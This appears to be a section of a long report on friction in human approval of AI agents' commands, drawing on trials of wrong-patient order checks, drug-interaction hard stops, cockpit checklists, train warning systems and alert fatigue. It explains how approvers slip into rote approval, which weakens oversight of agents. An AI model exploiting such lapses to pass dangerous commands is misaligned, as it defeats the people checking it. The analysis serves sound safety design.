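Checking the archive and writing the longer reason might take a minute, which adds up to almost 17 hours per 1,000 commands if it is required every time. In the earlier example, 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous and each one missed takes 24 hours to repair. Ignoring needless refusals, the requirement would have to stop an extra 35% of the dangerous commands to break even. If 2 in 100 are dangerous, it would have to stop only an extra 3.5%.

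*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for an American trial in which clinicians will have to justify certain risky opioid prescriptions only for patients whom a prediction model rates at elevated risk of an overdose. An AI safeguard could similarly require a full reason only for commands that are hard to undo and affect live data. This saves time, but nobody will have to give a reason when the model wrongly rates a dangerous case as safe.

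The form could also offer safer alternatives, such as moving the folder to another disk or hiding it for 30 days before deleting it. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which 402 American doctors responded to descriptions of common cases. Those who saw two or more suitable alternatives chose one 62% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw only one. Showing more than two made no further difference.

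Doctors may be less receptive with a real patient waiting. In the opioid trial by Kraemer and colleagues, clinicians saw the guideline 447 times after entering a prescription but opened the linked list of other treatments only 13 times. They had already decided what to prescribe, and seeing the alternatives took an extra click. An approval form would probably work better if it showed the safer command beside the original, ready to run, before asking the user to justify anything.

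## Delays, re-entered details and hard stops

A required reason is one kind of friction, and the table orders five others by how much they demand of the person. Friction can prevent a mistake only if the person has to learn something new to get past it, or uses the pause to look for new information.

| Friction | What the person must process to get past it | How to get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
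| Second click | Where the button is | Click twice |
| Forced wait | That the button now works | Look at something else in the meantime |
| Retyping a detail | The detail, such as a database's name | Copy it without asking whether it is the right one |
| Answering a question | Whatever the question asks about, perhaps from outside the prompt | Give an answer that would fit any case |
| Block that needs someone else | Whom to ask, and what would convince them | Find a way round, or drop the action |

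Before Terraform destroys any resources, it lists them and waits for someone to type "yes", unless the person or agent running it has turned the prompt off. Typing "yes" takes no more thought than clicking, because the answer is the same every time. If Terraform instead asked for the number of resources on the list, a user who expected to delete a handful but was about to delete many more would have to type the larger number. That might have stopped Grigorev, provided that he, and not the agent, had to type it.

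### Orders for the wrong patient

A doctor who has several patients' records open can easily order a drug for the wrong one. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted such errors by searching hospital records for orders that a clinician cancelled and then placed for a different patient. Each step had to happen within ten minutes, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. When the researchers telephoned the clinicians, they found that 170 of 223 such events were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had made 5,246 of these errors in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

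Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. The first group saw the patient's name, gender and age before ordering and had to click to confirm them. The second had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before opening the order screen. The third had no check. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, clicking to confirm reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

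Retyping a patient's initials may help a clinician notice that the wrong record is open. If she types the initials of the patient she has in mind, they won't match the record, and if she copies them from the screen, she at least has to read them. The extra time may also help. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it was 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial and 6.2 seconds in an emergency department that introduced a similar check, where clinicians who knew the system well needed only 4.0 seconds.

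Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system*, studied a forced wait in five emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, physicians saw a dialog for confirming the patient's identity, but they could not confirm it for the first 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the dialog was introduced.

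This reduction was larger than the one with Adelman's click, but that doesn't show that the delay was the reason. Green's team did not assign physicians at random or test the same dialog without the delay. The physicians kept the dialog open for 4.2 seconds on average, longer than they had to, so at least some of them were probably reading it.

The dialog added only about two minutes to a shift, but it took 1.5 hours of physicians' time to prevent each error, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each. Preventing an error would take longer where errors are rarer. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 in Adelman's study. At that rate, retyping would take almost eight hours for each error prevented if every session contained a single order. Real sessions often contain several orders, which would reduce that time.

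Both studies also counted only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. An hour and a half is a lot of time to spend preventing an error that someone was about to fix anyway. The checks probably also prevent wrong-patient orders that nobody notices, which would make them worth the time, but neither study measured those.

Some hospitals have reduced the same errors without adding any steps. Newborns often have no first name yet, so a ward may have records for Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. When one intensive care unit switched to names such as Wendysgirl Jackson, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers 2.6 million orders, found fewer errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. Neither study was randomised, and patients with photographs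 may have differed from those without. Still, a company could cheaply do something similar by giving its live database and the test copy clearly different names.

Friction can also fail to prevent the errors it targets. A randomised trial and several weaker studies found that letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient errors. American guidance used to recommend that hospital software impose this limit, which seemed sensible because clinicians had reported placing orders in the wrong record after an interruption. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* why the guidance has dropped the limit. Clinicians who needed a second record had resorted to borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth.

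### Dialogs that make people handle the text

Approving an agent's command is more like deciding whether to install unfamiliar software than like ordering a drug. Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) studied installation decisions in *Your Attention Please*. They sent people to a website for an unrelated task, where a dialog apparently from the operating system requested permission to install a plug-in. Some versions of the dialog contained clues that the software might be harmful.

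The researchers tried several ways of drawing attention to the important text. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the risky option, for example until the user had moved the mouse across the text or retyped it. People who saw the blocking dialogs were significantly less likely to ignore the clues than people who saw an ordinary dialog.

In another experiment, people repeatedly answered the same dialog, in which one field was useless at first and then contained information they needed. Those who had to wait for the field or interact with it were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the ordinary dialog. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* and again found that more people responded to the change when they had to interact with the text.

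These results fit Adelman's. Having to interact with text makes people more likely to notice what it says. In the repeated dialog, noticing was enough because anyone who read the field knew what to do. But an approver who doesn't know that `prod-eu-2` is the live database won't learn that by retyping the name, unless the prompt also displays "live customer data" beside it.

### Thinking before accepting advice

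A question can make people work out their own answer. Doctors have long used the term "cognitive forcing" for habits that interrupt a hasty diagnosis, such as asking what else it could be. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people which ingredient of a meal to replace, and with what, to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI system made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

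The experiment included three kinds of forcing. Some people had to decide before seeing the system's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the system simply showed its suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

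Later results are less encouraging about having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. People abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right.

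People were therefore about as willing to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one, which shows little sign of correct reliance, meaning accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The comparison is not quite fair, because the system may have been wrong mainly on hard questions, where people had reason to doubt themselves. Deciding first may still have helped, since the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first. But it did not solve the problem, as people's overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, while the AI system was right 77% of the time.

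In a third step, each person got one of six kinds of support, with 18 people in each group. Accuracy improved significantly for those who saw how confident the system was. It did not improve significantly for those who answered the AI system's questions about its suggestion, or for those who recorded their own confidence. According to the paper's abstract, these two kinds of support may have made decisions worse, but the groups were too small to show that. Everyone had also answered twice by then, so the support came late for prompting people to think.

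Perhaps a confidence level helped because it gave people new information about when to doubt the advice, whereas a question only led them to reconsider what they already knew.

Such designs also add work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs on their own, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six deliberately awkward versions. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its answer again after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions.

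All six awkward versions increased workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot, which took 3.2 minutes on average. The version with a word minimum took more than twice as long. Every awkward version took longer than writing without a chatbot, so the friction used up all the time the chatbot had saved. People remembered more of what they had written with most versions, especially the one that asked questions. The study did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting a chatbot's errors.

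Some participants worked around the word minimum. One filled the prompt with repeated letters, although the software was supposed to reject padding, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written.

The people who most need friction may also be the least willing to accept it. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, watched six designers use an AI tool that sometimes revealed its ideas slowly, one word at a time. Some used the wait to come up with their own ideas, but a designer who normally copied the tool's output word for word was just impatient. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast shows why the effect of a delay is hard to predict. It depends on what the person does while waiting, and a developer who switches to another window will learn nothing about the command.

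### A block that needed a telephone call

A hard stop is a block that the person at the screen cannot pass alone. The best evidence of the harm a hard stop can do comes from a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, led by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed dangerously.

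Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. For one group, the software refused any order that would put a patient on both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still override it, though doing so was deliberately inconvenient. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either enter prevention of a particular kind of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic or telephone the pharmacist. For the other group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist telephone the clinician with a warning.

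The block had a large effect. Clinicians did not order the drug again within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts in the first group, compared with 14% of the 148 alerts in the second group.

But four patients in the first group waited up to three days for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The ethics board ended the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving it out for half of the clinicians would be unethical.

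Accounts differ on whether the delays did any harm. Penn Medicine writes that none of the four patients was harmed, while HealthExec quotes Strom as saying that the block "later caused harm". David Bates, who wrote an editorial about the trial, pointed out that the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections, and he thought that going without it was riskier for those patients than taking both drugs.

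The trial's measure of success did not capture this problem, because it counted an order as prevented if the clinician did not repeat it within ten minutes, whether the clinician had chosen a safer drug or forgotten about the patient. Clinicians in the first group held back after 111 of their 194 alerts. At the second group's rate, they would have held back after about 26. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders, and the researchers found four delayed treatments, or one for every 21 of these orders. Four delays are too few for a reliable rate. The number of serious bleeds the block prevented is also unknown, so the figures don't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

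Strom attributes the delays to clinicians getting distracted and never making the call. If so, a block meant to prevent a mistake gave people an opportunity for a lapse. The software could have reduced this risk by alerting the pharmacist itself, or by reminding the clinician until someone had settled the question. A company that holds an agent's command for a second approver could do the same, and name a deputy in case the approver is asleep.

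The trial also shows a gap in the database example from earlier sections, which assumed that a needless refusal wastes only a minute. If one of the careful reviewer's ten or so needless refusals had held up an urgent fix and caused a day's outage, that outage would have cancelled out the 24 hours of repair saved.

A milder alert avoids such delays but may achieve nothing. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested one that required a response when clinicians ordered an anti-inflammatory painkiller for patients on warfarin. Clinicians who saw it dropped the order 25% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw an ordinary alert. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, and the two trials involved different drugs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the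 alert's strength. But requiring a response clearly had much less effect than the block.

Harm from a prescribing alert is easy to miss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia delays, it mentions a hospital alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. That alert would have looked successful to a researcher who counted only prescriptions, but surgical wound infections rose after its introduction.

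### Friction on one option

In both groups of the hard-stop trial, a clinician and a pharmacist could end up discussing the same order by telephone, but the groups differed in who had to make the call. If nobody called, the patient went without the second drug under the block, whereas under the usual practice the order presumably stood unless the clinician changed it. Like requiring a reason for only one choice, adding friction to one option shifts choices towards the other, and some of that shift comes from people who never get round to choosing.

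Whether this helps depends on how often the easier option is right. An extra step before approving a deletion is usually harmless because the deletion can wait, but it would be dangerous if the agent were asking to disconnect a server that was leaking customer data.

Designers sometimes add friction when users disagree with an AI system. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) simulated psychologists who could accept an AI system's mental health diagnosis with one click but had to complete an extra confirmation step to change it. They report that the extra step raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. This figure comes from 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded interviews, and no real psychologists took part.

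In the simulation, a program gave each possible response a probability and then picked one at random. If it picked a change to the diagnosis with a probability below a set threshold, a further rule turned the change into acceptance, so acceptance was bound to rise. The 22.9 points measure how much this rule altered the simulated decisions, and real psychologists might react much more or much less. The paper also concludes that the extra step hardly slows the work, since 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, but no person could read a case in that time.

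Even if real clinicians responded the same way, higher acceptance would not necessarily mean better diagnoses. Under two of the three sets of assumptions, the simulated confirmation step also reduced decisions to rate a patient as more severely ill than the AI system did, by two to three percentage points. Cenacchi and colleagues present this as a benefit, because needless referrals are expensive and worry patients. But some of those patients would really be more ill than the system had rated them, and catching such cases is a large part of why a psychologist checks the diagnosis.

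Adelman's retyping check avoids this tilt. Clinicians had to identify the patient before the order screen opened, so the step took the same effort whatever they went on to order. An approval prompt could likewise require people to name the system the command will affect before they can choose either "allow" or "refuse".

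## How checks turn into habit

Having to name the affected system before choosing "allow" or "refuse" makes a person read the name, at least at first. Suppose a developer does this every day, and her agent nearly always works on the same test copy, `test-eu-1`. For the first few prompts, she reads the name and types it. A few weeks later, she types it as soon as the box appears, without reading the name or the command. The log looks the same as before. Almost all the commands are harmless, so nothing makes her start reading again.

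A user who approves commands without reading them has slipped into rote compliance, which means performing the visible steps of a check without doing the checking. This habit forms easily because skipping the reading saves time at once, while harm is rare. If reading takes five seconds and 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, the user has an even chance of seeing no dangerous command in the first 350 or so prompts. If so, she will have saved almost half an hour by not reading, and will have learned from experience that reading seems to waste time.

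In a talk published in *JR East Technical Review*, the head of the Japanese railway company's safety laboratory says that safer equipment gives workers fewer chances to learn why a step matters by getting it wrong and seeing what happens. They may end up knowing a procedure without knowing what it is for. The talk includes no measurements, but the argument is plausible and would apply to AI agents too. As an agent improves, or as an automated filter removes more of its dangerous commands, its user will see fewer of them and have less reason to keep looking.

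### Four processes that look the same in a log

A developer who approves a dangerous command after hundreds of harmless ones may have stopped noticing the prompts. Or she may have looked at this one but given up too soon, been tired, or decided that reading it wasn't worth the trouble. These causes have different remedies, but the log shows the same approval for all of them.

| Process | What happens | Likely remedy |
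|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The prompt no longer attracts attention | Fewer needless prompts, or prompts that change their appearance |
| Missing rare targets | The person looks, but expects to find nothing and stops early | A chance to correct the answer, or more frequent targets, including planted ones |
| Fatigue | The person checks less well after a long spell of work | Breaks and fewer checks |
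| Deliberate shortcut | The person decides to skip a step | Make the step quicker, explain it, drop it, or record whether people do it |

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) is the best-known evidence on rare targets. People looked for tools in crowded pictures of objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one stopped searching sooner.

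Some of these misses may be slips of the finger, since someone who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row can press it again just as the tool comes into view. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer in a similar task, and the extra misses largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more complicated pictures, like those from an airport baggage scanner, even when they could correct themselves. A few seconds to cancel an approval should therefore help someone who realises at once that they pressed the wrong key, but it won't help someone who stopped reading halfway through the command.

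Reading a command is only roughly like searching a picture, because a person can look straight at a dangerous command and not recognise it. But dangerous commands may be much rarer than one in a hundred, and developers have other work to do, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better than Wolfe's volunteers.

Several of these processes can operate at once. The factory workers in Fukushima who made three times as many calls became slightly more tired, but they were also repeating calls that almost never revealed a problem. People who approve agents' commands catch fewer of the dangerous ones as they see more prompts, and any of the four processes could explain this decline. Longer breaks alone will do little for users who have decided that the prompts are pointless.

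### A horn that drivers cancel before it sounds

British trains have an Automatic Warning System (AWS) that drivers must respond to before most signals that require caution. As a train approaches a signal, the system sounds a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it is yellow or red. If the driver doesn't press a button to cancel the horn, the train brakes automatically. Pressing the button also sets a visual reminder on the desk, which drivers call the "sunflower".

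The button is meant to show that the driver has noticed the warning, but the equipment registers only that someone pressed it. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, asked 277 drivers whether they had ever cancelled a warning "automatically". More than half (155) said they had, most of them only a few times. About 2% of drivers said it happened every day.

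The true figures may be higher, because people can't easily count things they do without noticing. But cancelling the horn by reflex is not always dangerous, since a driver who saw the yellow signal well in advance may still brake in time.

McLeod and colleagues also looked at a small sample of data from train recorders. In seven of eleven cases, the driver was already operating the button before the horn began, probably after seeing the AWS magnet on the track ahead. When drivers waited for the horn, they took an average of 0.6 seconds to cancel it, which is enough time to react to a sound but hardly enough to work out what it refers to. Eleven cancellations are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a driver can complete the response before the warning sounds.

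In incident records from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of a train passing a red signal was a driver who failed to respond to an earlier caution signal. These drivers cancelled the horn correctly but then didn't brake as the situation required.

McLeod and colleagues think reflex is only part of the cause and that many of these drivers made a "mode error", meaning that they took the warning to refer to something else. Railways have extended AWS to speed restrictions and some level crossings, and the horn sounds the same for all of them. In one scenario they analysed, the horn sounds for a speed restriction that trains on that stretch can't accelerate enough to break. Drivers learn to cancel the warning and carry on. One day, the signal just before the restriction is at caution. The horn sounds twice, the sunflower now stands for both warnings, and the driver may remember only the usual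 one.

In that case, a driver who ignored the horn on every earlier trip was right each time. Removing the horn that never matters would be more useful than telling drivers to take every horn seriously. McLeod and colleagues suggest doing this by, for example, lowering the speed limit on the stretch before it, so that there is no longer a drop to warn about. They also suggest leaving some restrictions to a separate system that can brake a speeding train without first sounding a warning.

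Removing warnings also has drawbacks. The drivers thought the network would be less safe if the horn sounded only for signals, even though they ranked three kinds of speed restriction as the uses of AWS most likely to increase risk. Both opinions may be correct, since a warning can prevent some accidents while weakening drivers' response to the next warning.

Approval prompts can have the same fault. If an agent's program shows the same box for listing files and for deleting a database, users learn to respond to the box rather than to the command. Showing the two requests differently would help, if the software can identify dangerous commands.

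### The look disappears before the words

People can point and call out of habit, without checking what they are pointing at, even though this involves more steps than pressing a button. A button press may seem especially likely to become a reflex because it takes so little effort.

Kajita tested this in a second experiment, scoring pointing, calling and looking separately. Looking meant turning the face squarely towards the characters on display. People got faster as the task went on. Without time pressure, they kept doing all three. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling, but later in the task they sometimes did not look.

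Kajita suggests that people found looking a nuisance and may have deliberately skipped it to answer faster. If so, this was a shortcut rather than habituation, and less time pressure would be a better remedy than a new gesture. The thesis is available only as an abstract, which doesn't give the number of participants or how often they failed to look. The finding is still a reason for caution about using the method on a screen. Haga's students usually looked where they pointed, but they were not in a hurry, and Kajita's results suggest that people in a hurry can point without looking.

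Airline pilots also sometimes answer checklist items without checking them properly. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary airline flights from the spare seat in the cockpit. On 43 occasions, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said that something was correctly set when it wasn't. One first officer never looked up from the card to verify switches on the overhead panel. A captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off.

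This is a small share of the answers pilots gave. One of the airlines had 197 items across its checklists, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots made well under 1% of the errors they could have made. The count is also imprecise, because Berman had to use the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. He could have missed a pilot who faced the right panel but looked at the wrong switch.

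Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots who have just set the controls may answer from memory, and may be remembering an earlier flight, perhaps one only a few hours before. The spoken answer can also become so automatic that pilots don't realise they haven't looked. Or they may look briefly and see what they expect. A nurse may do the same when she compares two names that nearly always match.

Colleagues don't reliably correct these habits. Crews corrected only 28 of 194 departures from checklist procedure (14%) and only one of 113 omissions of a required verification. First officers pointed out 12% of the captain's deviations when the captain was flying, while captains pointed out 28% of the first officer's when the first officer was flying. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or been reluctant to correct a superior over something that seemed trivial.

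Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard. Another 8.5% put the aircraft into a state the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or heading. Pilots could therefore learn little from daily experience about which omissions were dangerous.

On 48 occasions, pilots skipped the initial pass, in which they should have set the controls from memory, and used the checklist as a list of instructions instead. This removed a layer of protection even though they still read every item aloud, because there was no earlier work to check. Steps that belonged only to the initial pass, such as scanning the instruments for failure warnings, could be missed completely.

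Another habit made a human check depend on the machine it was supposed to check. As an aircraft neared its assigned altitude, one pilot had to call out "one thousand to go" just before a chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often by speaking only after the chime prompted them. The late call still drew attention to the altitude, but if someone had set the automation incorrectly, the chime might not sound and the pilot might not make the call at all. An approver who reads an agent's explanation before looking at the command has a similar problem, because the explanation will leave out any danger the agent missed.

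In rare cases, an omitted check contributes to a disaster. According to *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008), crew error was the main cause of 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and didn't catch the omission with the checklist. We can't work out from these five how often checklists fail, because a list of accidents leaves out the crews who caught their omissions.

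Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe how such a failure can happen. A captain glances over the air panel, where everything seems to be in its usual position. The first officer reads out "Pressurization?" and the captain looks at one dial and answers "Set". The aircraft climbs without cabin pressure and a warning horn sounds. The crew hear the same horn in tests of the take-off warning before every flight, so they think of that meaning first, fail to recognise the other, and lose consciousness. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts how a very similar sequence, including the confusion over the horn, led to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in Greece in 2005.

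### A control check that two pilots stopped doing

Pilots who answer without looking may believe they have checked, but the crew of a private jet that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 seems to have knowingly abandoned a check.

The jet, a Gulfstream G-IV, had a gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. The pilots forgot to release it. They also didn't move the controls as far as they would go in each direction before take-off, a required check that would have revealed the lock immediately. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, found that the pilots had not done a complete control check before 98% of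 their previous 175 take-offs.

The recorder data make a momentary lapse an unlikely explanation. NTSB found that, of 176 take-offs including the last one, two had a complete check, 16 had a partial one and 158 had none. The crew had moved two of the three main controls only 12 flights before the accident, so they evidently still knew how to do the check. NTSB concludes that they had probably decided at some point to skip it, and that skipping it had become their normal practice.

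The NTSB couldn't interview the pilots, so it does not know whether they made a conscious decision that night. A shortcut that begins as a violation can become a habit, and after 150 flights a crew may take it without deciding to. Reminding such a crew of the rule could have little effect unless something also interrupted the routine.

The NTSB calls the general process "procedural drift". People who do a check many times without seeing it prevent anything start to think it unimportant and put their effort elsewhere. The two pilots had flown almost exclusively with each other for years, so neither had to justify skipping the check to a newcomer. At a large airline, pilots often fly with strangers and need a standard routine to work together.

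The cockpit observations don't necessarily contradict this explanation, even though crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. The clearest increase was in the procedures for operating the aircraft, where unfamiliar colleagues may simply coordinate badly. Established pairs can more easily agree to drop a step. Changing partners would help with that, but it could also lead to more accidental errors.

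The company's own controls did not detect the drift. Under its manual, pilots could be dismissed for wilfully disregarding procedures, but the chief pilot, who had to enforce them, was one of the two pilots. Outside auditors found in 2012 that the company had suitable checklists and that its pilots used them in annual simulator tests. They did not observe a flight, and the NTSB doubts that doing so would have revealed the full extent of the problem. A crew can easily do a neglected check when an auditor is sitting behind them, but the recorder also covers flights without an observer.

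The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common such omissions were. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%.

The Bedford crew was therefore extreme in skipping the check entirely on 90% of its take-offs. The 2% of flights with no check at all is the more relevant figure for a gust lock that holds all the main controls, because even a partial check would usually reveal one. About one flight in 50 still left without a test that could have prevented the crash. The real rate may be higher, because only about 1% of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those operators are probably more careful than the rest.

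The crash seems to have changed behaviour for a while. Crews skipped the whole check on an average of 2.8% of flights before it and 1.5% afterwards. The rate fell to a low of 0.9% about five months after the accident, but by the end of December 2015 it was back at the three-year average of 2.0%. Part of the apparent improvement may have come before the crash, since an unusually bad January in 2013 (6.3%) raises the pre-crash average. Partial checks hardly changed. Even a crash in the crews' own line of work that killed seven people reduced complete omissions only temporarily, at best, so a company probably can't rely on one alarming story about a deleted database to keep its staff reading prompts.

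The Bedford crew also missed a sign that they only had to watch for. As a G-IV accelerates, the airflow should move the control column back from its forward position by about 80 knots. It had done so on all 175 earlier take-offs in the recording. This time the column didn't move, and neither pilot seems to have noticed. The NTSB thinks they were probably not watching closely because the movement had never failed to happen, and that a problem with the throttles also distracted the captain. People who have deliberately skipped one check can therefore also miss a later one because failures are rare or because they are distracted.

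### Surgical checklists that were complete on paper

A flight recorder logs what an aircraft's controls did, but hospitals usually rely on staff to report whether they completed the surgical checklist. These reports can keep showing full completion even as the checks get worse.

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading*, by Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, describes a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the surgical safety checklist, while observers who watched the operations found 3.5%. According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, an American hospital reported 97.6% compliance, but audio recordings showed that teams carried out the checklist precisely only 73.6% of the time.

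The two hospitals probably used different standards, so the gap between 3.5% and 73.6% doesn't show how much better one was. Low compliance rates can also include teams that did most of the checks, because one missing item can make a checklist incomplete. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. This suggests that some teams may never have learned to do it properly. Staff who never formed a good habit need training, but those who have lost one may need fewer items or a reason to care.

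In the interviews reported in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several staff said that colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. These findings lend some support to Gawande's suspicion that many teams in Ontario did not use the checklist properly, but they don't prove it, because the Ontario researchers did not observe the operations.

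Where staff can skip the form, the decline may be easier to see. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports that researchers found checklists for 41 of 46 operations under general anaesthetic (89%) in May 2012, soon after staff had been trained. In November, they found checklists for 7 of 38 operations (18%). Only 21% of all the checklists they found had every item filled in.

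Checklist use probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain because 46 of the 187 checklists had no date and are missing from the monthly figures. From September to November, the researchers found 30 dated checklists for 107 operations. If all the undated ones came from those months, which is unlikely, the rate would have been 71%, higher than in the months before.

Making the form compulsory would keep it from disappearing, but it could also lead people to tick more boxes without doing the checks. A company that requires a typed reason for every override faces the same risk. If it rejects empty boxes, the log will be complete, but the company will no longer be able to tell from it which users have stopped thinking.

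### Repeated alerts and warnings that change

Hospital software records every alert and the clinician's response, so researchers can test whether repetition itself weakens the response. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and more than 300,000 drug alerts.

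Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to explain the result.

A 30% fall in the acceptance rate can mean that clinicians accept fewer reminders in total even though they receive more. Suppose they get three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, roughly as the typical clinician in the study did. They accept 0.6 reminders per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, they accept only 0.56.

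This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the fall. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug alerts were also more likely, not less, to accept reminders about care. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this result.

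Repeated overrides don't always mean that clinicians are inattentive either. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88% of the repeats for the same patient. A patient who refused a vaccine in March may refuse it again in June. The clinician would be right to override the reminder each time, but would also get practice at dismissing it.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no general decline in response. If repetition alone weakened the response, the reminders should have worked best at first and then less well. Only the response to a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, possibly because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The response to two others rose slowly before falling.

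This is evidence against a simple form of habituation, but only six reminders qualified for the analysis. The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been used to the format when the new ones arrived. But Ancker and colleagues report that in an earlier randomised trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

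Timing may explain some dismissals that look like habituation. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. Changing the alert's colour wouldn't help, but staff might respond if it appeared when they were making the relevant decision.

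Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, tested whether changing the appearance of computer security warnings helps when people have stopped noticing them. They scanned people's brains while showing them warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and fell further with later repetitions. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance each time. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also found less habituation to these warnings.

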